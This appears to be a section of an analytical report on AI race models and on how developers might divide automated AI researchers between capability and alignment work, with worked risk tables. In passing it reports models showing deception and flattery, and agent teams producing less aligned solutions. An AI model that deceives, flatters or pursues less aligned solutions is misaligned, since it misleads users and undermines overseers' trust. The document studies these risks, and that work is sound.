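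## What the models imply for dividing automated research labour

A developer that runs thousands of automated researchers has to decide how many should work on capabilities and how many on alignment. In a race model, the share working on alignment is the developer's safety effort. But none of the models covered so far describes workers that a developer can copy at will and reassign within minutes. Applying the models to automated research labour is therefore an inference, and some results carry over better than others.

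### What AI researchers do now

By June 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing about 80 percent of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Code reviewers had become the bottleneck. This helps explain why research has sped up much less than one might expect from the 80 percent figure. If writing code once took 40 percent of researchers' time and now took none, their work would go only 1.7 times as fast. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

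AI systems can do some alignment research too. In Anthropic's August 2026 study *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude proposed, tested and improved training methods to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. It found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. For deception, it closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

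These are impressive results on problems that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress towards aligned AI in general. Race models are mostly about failures that public tests may not reveal in time. The automated researchers may also be a source of risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an experiment in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

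The best-known figure for the share of resources going to alignment comes from OpenAI, which promised in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team responsible never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as its total computing power grew. If a developer's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, 20 percent of what it has today is 1.25 percent of what it will have in two years. Gan's own figure of 5 percent for safety is an assumption.

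### More labour and the alignment share

An abundance of AI researchers is like a fall in the price of research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study such a fall in a model where developers buy computing power, which AI researchers also run on, and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses C units on performance and S units on safety, then

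p = B·Cᵝ and s = A·Sᵅ/pᶿ,

where p is its performance and s is the odds that its AI is safe. Odds of 9 mean a 90 percent chance. A and B measure how productive the work is, α and β measure how much extra work adds, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance.

Multiplying both C and S by k multiplies the odds of safety by k^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, cheaper computing power lowers the risk if θ is below α/β and raises it if θ is above that. They found this by solving the model for many combinations of values, rather than by mathematical proof.

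The alignment share can be a misleading measure of how safe developers are. Suppose two evenly matched developers each have a fixed amount of labour. Only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, and the developers lose nothing beyond the prize if it does. Let α and β both be 0.5, so the turning point is at θ = 1. With A and B chosen so that the risk starts at 10 percent, the formulas give these results.

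| Effect of performance on safety | Labour | Alignment share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (θ = 0) | Initial amount | 17% | 10% |
| None (θ = 0) | 100 times as much | 4% | 2% |
| Strong (θ = 2) | Initial amount | 25% | 10% |
| Strong (θ = 2) | 100 times as much | 70% | 21% |

When performance doesn't make safety harder, developers with 100 times the labour do 25 times as much alignment work. The share of their labour that goes to alignment still falls, because a catastrophe is already unlikely and more capability work can still win the race. When performance makes safety much harder, developers move most of their labour to alignment, but the risk of catastrophe still doubles. A developer's alignment share and its risk may therefore rise or fall together.

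Nobody knows which case better describes the AI systems that race models are about. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether extra resources help depends instead on the number of firms.

### When one developer has cheaper labour

Jensen and colleagues also model an outsider, such as a government or a cloud company, giving one developer a discount on computing power. The developer can use the discounted computing power for anything, so the discount doesn't directly fund safety work.

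A large enough discount brings the risk close to zero, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap computing power on safety. But unless θ is low, a small discount makes the race more dangerous. The result for large discounts assumes the prize has a fixed value. If better AI were worth more, the winner would have a reason to trade some safety for performance even without a rival.

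Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power, and an outsider can halve the price of computing power for either one. If safety gets much harder to achieve as performance rises, helping the stronger developer is better than helping the weaker one, but helping neither is best. Helping the developer that fears a catastrophe more can also be a mistake, because its less worried rival then cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for that.

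AI researchers could produce the same effect without an outsider. A developer with better AI gets more research from each chip, which is like a discount that its rivals don't receive. If the model is right, a slight advantage could be worse than none, while an overwhelming one would be safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts that a developer receives only if it commits to a level of safety. An owner of AI researchers could offer a similar bargain by lending them to other developers only for alignment work.

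### When alignment research becomes more productive

If AI researchers found a cheap way to align many AI systems and every developer learned about it, the systems released a few years later could be just as risky as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains how this could happen, using a 2022 model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. SPT stands for safety-performance trade-off, meaning that at any time, developers can reach only a certain maximum performance at each level of safety. A breakthrough makes the same performance safer, but it also lets developers take on more ambitious systems to beat their rivals. This is risk compensation, as when people drive faster because they are wearing seatbelts.

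An example with invented numbers shows how competition can cancel the whole benefit of better alignment methods. Two developers each choose a performance level p. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability p/a, where a measures how good alignment methods are. Each developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the sum of both, and it gets nothing if it loses or if there is a catastrophe. In equilibrium, both choose p = a/3, so the risk is one third however good the methods are. Now suppose the technology limits performance to 20.

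| Quality of alignment methods (a) | Performance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 120 | 20 | 17% |
| 240 | 20 | 8% |

After the first doubling, developers double their performance from 10, so the risk stays the same instead of halving. They have then reached a limit, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, so further alignment work makes them safer. It concludes that alignment research helps most when developers are already careless, because they are then at the boundary and can't respond by raising their performance. Stafford and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about hostile states.

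In special cases, a safety improvement can raise the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. But the performance boundary may be less reliable protection than it seems, because the model leaves out discoveries that push the boundary outwards. A developer with many AI researchers working on capabilities would be pushing it outwards all the time.

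In Gan's model, racing cancels only part of the benefit. The table shows the results when developers learn more or less from a month of safety research than in the baseline.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers kept their original speed | Computing power for capability research in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
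| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

In the last three rows, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. It can't cancel much more because capability research has diminishing returns. Raising its share of computing power from 50 to 61 percent brings the finish forward by only about a month. When productivity doubles, developers also reach the 95 percent limit and can't speed up any further.

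Some of this extra speed is reasonable. When safety research becomes a quarter more productive, developers under a common rule also shorten their takeoff period, from 69 months to about 58, because another month of delay now removes less hazard. Speeding up after an alignment breakthrough therefore isn't enough to show that developers have become reckless. Their speed has to be compared with what it would be under the common rule.

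Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms then give up less growth by pacing (advancing only as fast as safety does). The earlier example of their model used an α of 20 percent and a β of 10 percent. With those values and a hazard of 4 percent a year whenever a firm is beyond the safety threshold, racing is the only equilibrium when safety advances at half of full speed. At three quarters of full speed, pacing is also an equilibrium. Above four fifths, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

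If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows as firms move further beyond the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed. With the same values and a discount rate of 15 percent, this happens if each year's worth of capability beyond the threshold adds no more than one percentage point to the annual hazard. But the race is much less dangerous when safety nearly keeps up. With an increase of one percentage point, 20 years of racing carries a 63 percent chance of catastrophe if safety advances at half of full speed, and 2 percent if it advances at 99 percent.

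In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can't choose how fast safety advances, but a developer with AI researchers could try to speed it up. Both firms face the same safety threshold, so a firm that paid for alignment research would also protect its rival. Each would therefore be tempted to leave the work to the other. Publishing alignment results spreads their benefit but doesn't remove this temptation.

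### Requiring an alignment share

A government or an agreement between developers could require every developer to use a minimum share of its resources for alignment. Gan calculates what happens when every developer must use more of its computing power for safety.

| Required safety share | Computing power for capability research in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
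| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent makes safety learning only 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of it needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. Developers also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk is 53.6 percent. If they had kept that share at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent.

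In the last row, safety and capability research take up all the computing power, leaving none for customers. Real developers need the money from their customers, so they would probably speed up less than this. Gan fixes the safety share because of the same simplification. Serving customers has no value in the model, so a developer free to choose would move that computing power into safety. The model can therefore show only how a developer would react to a share set by someone else, not what share it would choose for itself.

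As the last column shows, capping capability research improves safety far more in this model than setting a minimum for safety research. This suggests limiting how many automated researchers work on capabilities, regardless of what the rest work on. The advantage of a cap depends on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge comes mainly with time.

### What changes when labour can move at once

In Gan's calibrated model, AI speeds up research on capabilities but not on safety. By the end of the takeoff period, the same computing power advances capabilities ten times as fast as at the start. A month of safety research yields the same amount of knowledge throughout, although Gan's general formula allows that amount to grow as AI improves.

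The rate of learning from alignment research doesn't grow with the number of chips either. After 18 months, a developer has eight times as much computing power, yet spending 5 percent of it on alignment research yields no more learning per month than before. If diminishing returns applied to the amount of computing power instead of the share, the developer would by then be learning 1.9 times as fast. Gan's numbers therefore fit a world in which AI is much better at capability research than at alignment research. Anthropic's August study gives some reason to doubt that this gap exists for failures that are easy to measure, but it may well exist for other failures.

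Gan's developers also keep the same research share for the whole race. A developer with AI researchers could instead put nearly all of them on capabilities at first and move them to alignment just before the most dangerous stage. By then the researchers would be better at the job, and in Gan's calibration three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months of an 18-month race. But the plan fails if alignment research takes time that extra researchers can't save, for example because they have to train a new model and watch how it behaves. Each developer could also promise to switch later without slowing its capabilities work now, and then be tempted to wait a little longer, since the first to move its researchers falls behind.

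Mobile labour also makes an agreement harder to check, because a developer could reassign its AI researchers between inspections. Fast AI researchers would achieve more before a rival noticed. Fast AI researchers would also let the rival respond quickly once it noticed, so the delay before detection matters more than the delay after it.

Human labour may still be the scarcest kind. If people have to check what AI researchers produce, counting AI researchers overstates the alignment effort of a developer that assigns half of them to alignment but nearly all of its human reviewers to capabilities. Alignment results may also need more careful checking than capability results, because an alignment method that only appears to work can do more harm than having no method.

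### When a developer would choose alignment without being forced

The earlier example based on Jensen and colleagues' formulas also shows what would make a developer choose more alignment work. When performance didn't make safety harder and each developer had 100 times the initial labour, each gave 4 percent of its labour to alignment. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

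| Change | Alignment share | Risk from the developer's AI if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2.2% |
| Each developer rates a catastrophe as nine times as bad as winning is good | 18% | 1.1% |
| Extra labour adds much less to capabilities (β = 0.1) | 12% | 1.3% |
| The developer has a 90 percent chance of winning | 12% | 1.3% |

The most direct way to raise the share of automated research labour spent on alignment is for the developer to bear more of the harm from a catastrophe and to believe that one could happen. This works even while the rival is still racing.

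Labour could also become so plentiful that adding more hardly speeds up capabilities. Multiplying labour by 100 raises performance tenfold when β is 0.5, but by only about 60 percent when β is 0.1. β might be this low if progress depended mainly on chips for experiments or on human reviewers. A developer would then lose little by moving AI researchers to alignment. However, many alignment experiments need the same chips and reviewers, so the surplus labour would be most useful for work that needs few of either, such as reading records of what other AI systems have done.

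A comfortable lead has a similar effect, because a developer that will probably win anyway gains little from more capability work. But if rivals begin to catch up, the developer can move its AI researchers back to capability work as quickly as it moved them to alignment.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* is more hopeful about developers it calls reasonable. It argues that if added usefulness brings diminishing returns, capability research makes these developers willing to give up more usefulness for safety. This resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies spend more on safety. Redwood's argument is less convincing for a close race, where even a small gain in capability can decide who gets the prize.

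Alignment work that also makes the product more valuable doesn't depend on these conditions, so they matter most for alignment work that customers wouldn't notice.

A developer might also choose alignment on condition that its rivals do the same. In the example, capability work only decides who gets the prize, so if both developers could commit to the same division of labour, each would have an even chance of winning regardless of the split. They would then want nearly all of their AI researchers on alignment. Real developers would choose a lower share, since better AI is valuable even to a company with no rivals. They would still want more alignment work than either would do without an agreement, provided that each could check what the other's AI researchers were doing.
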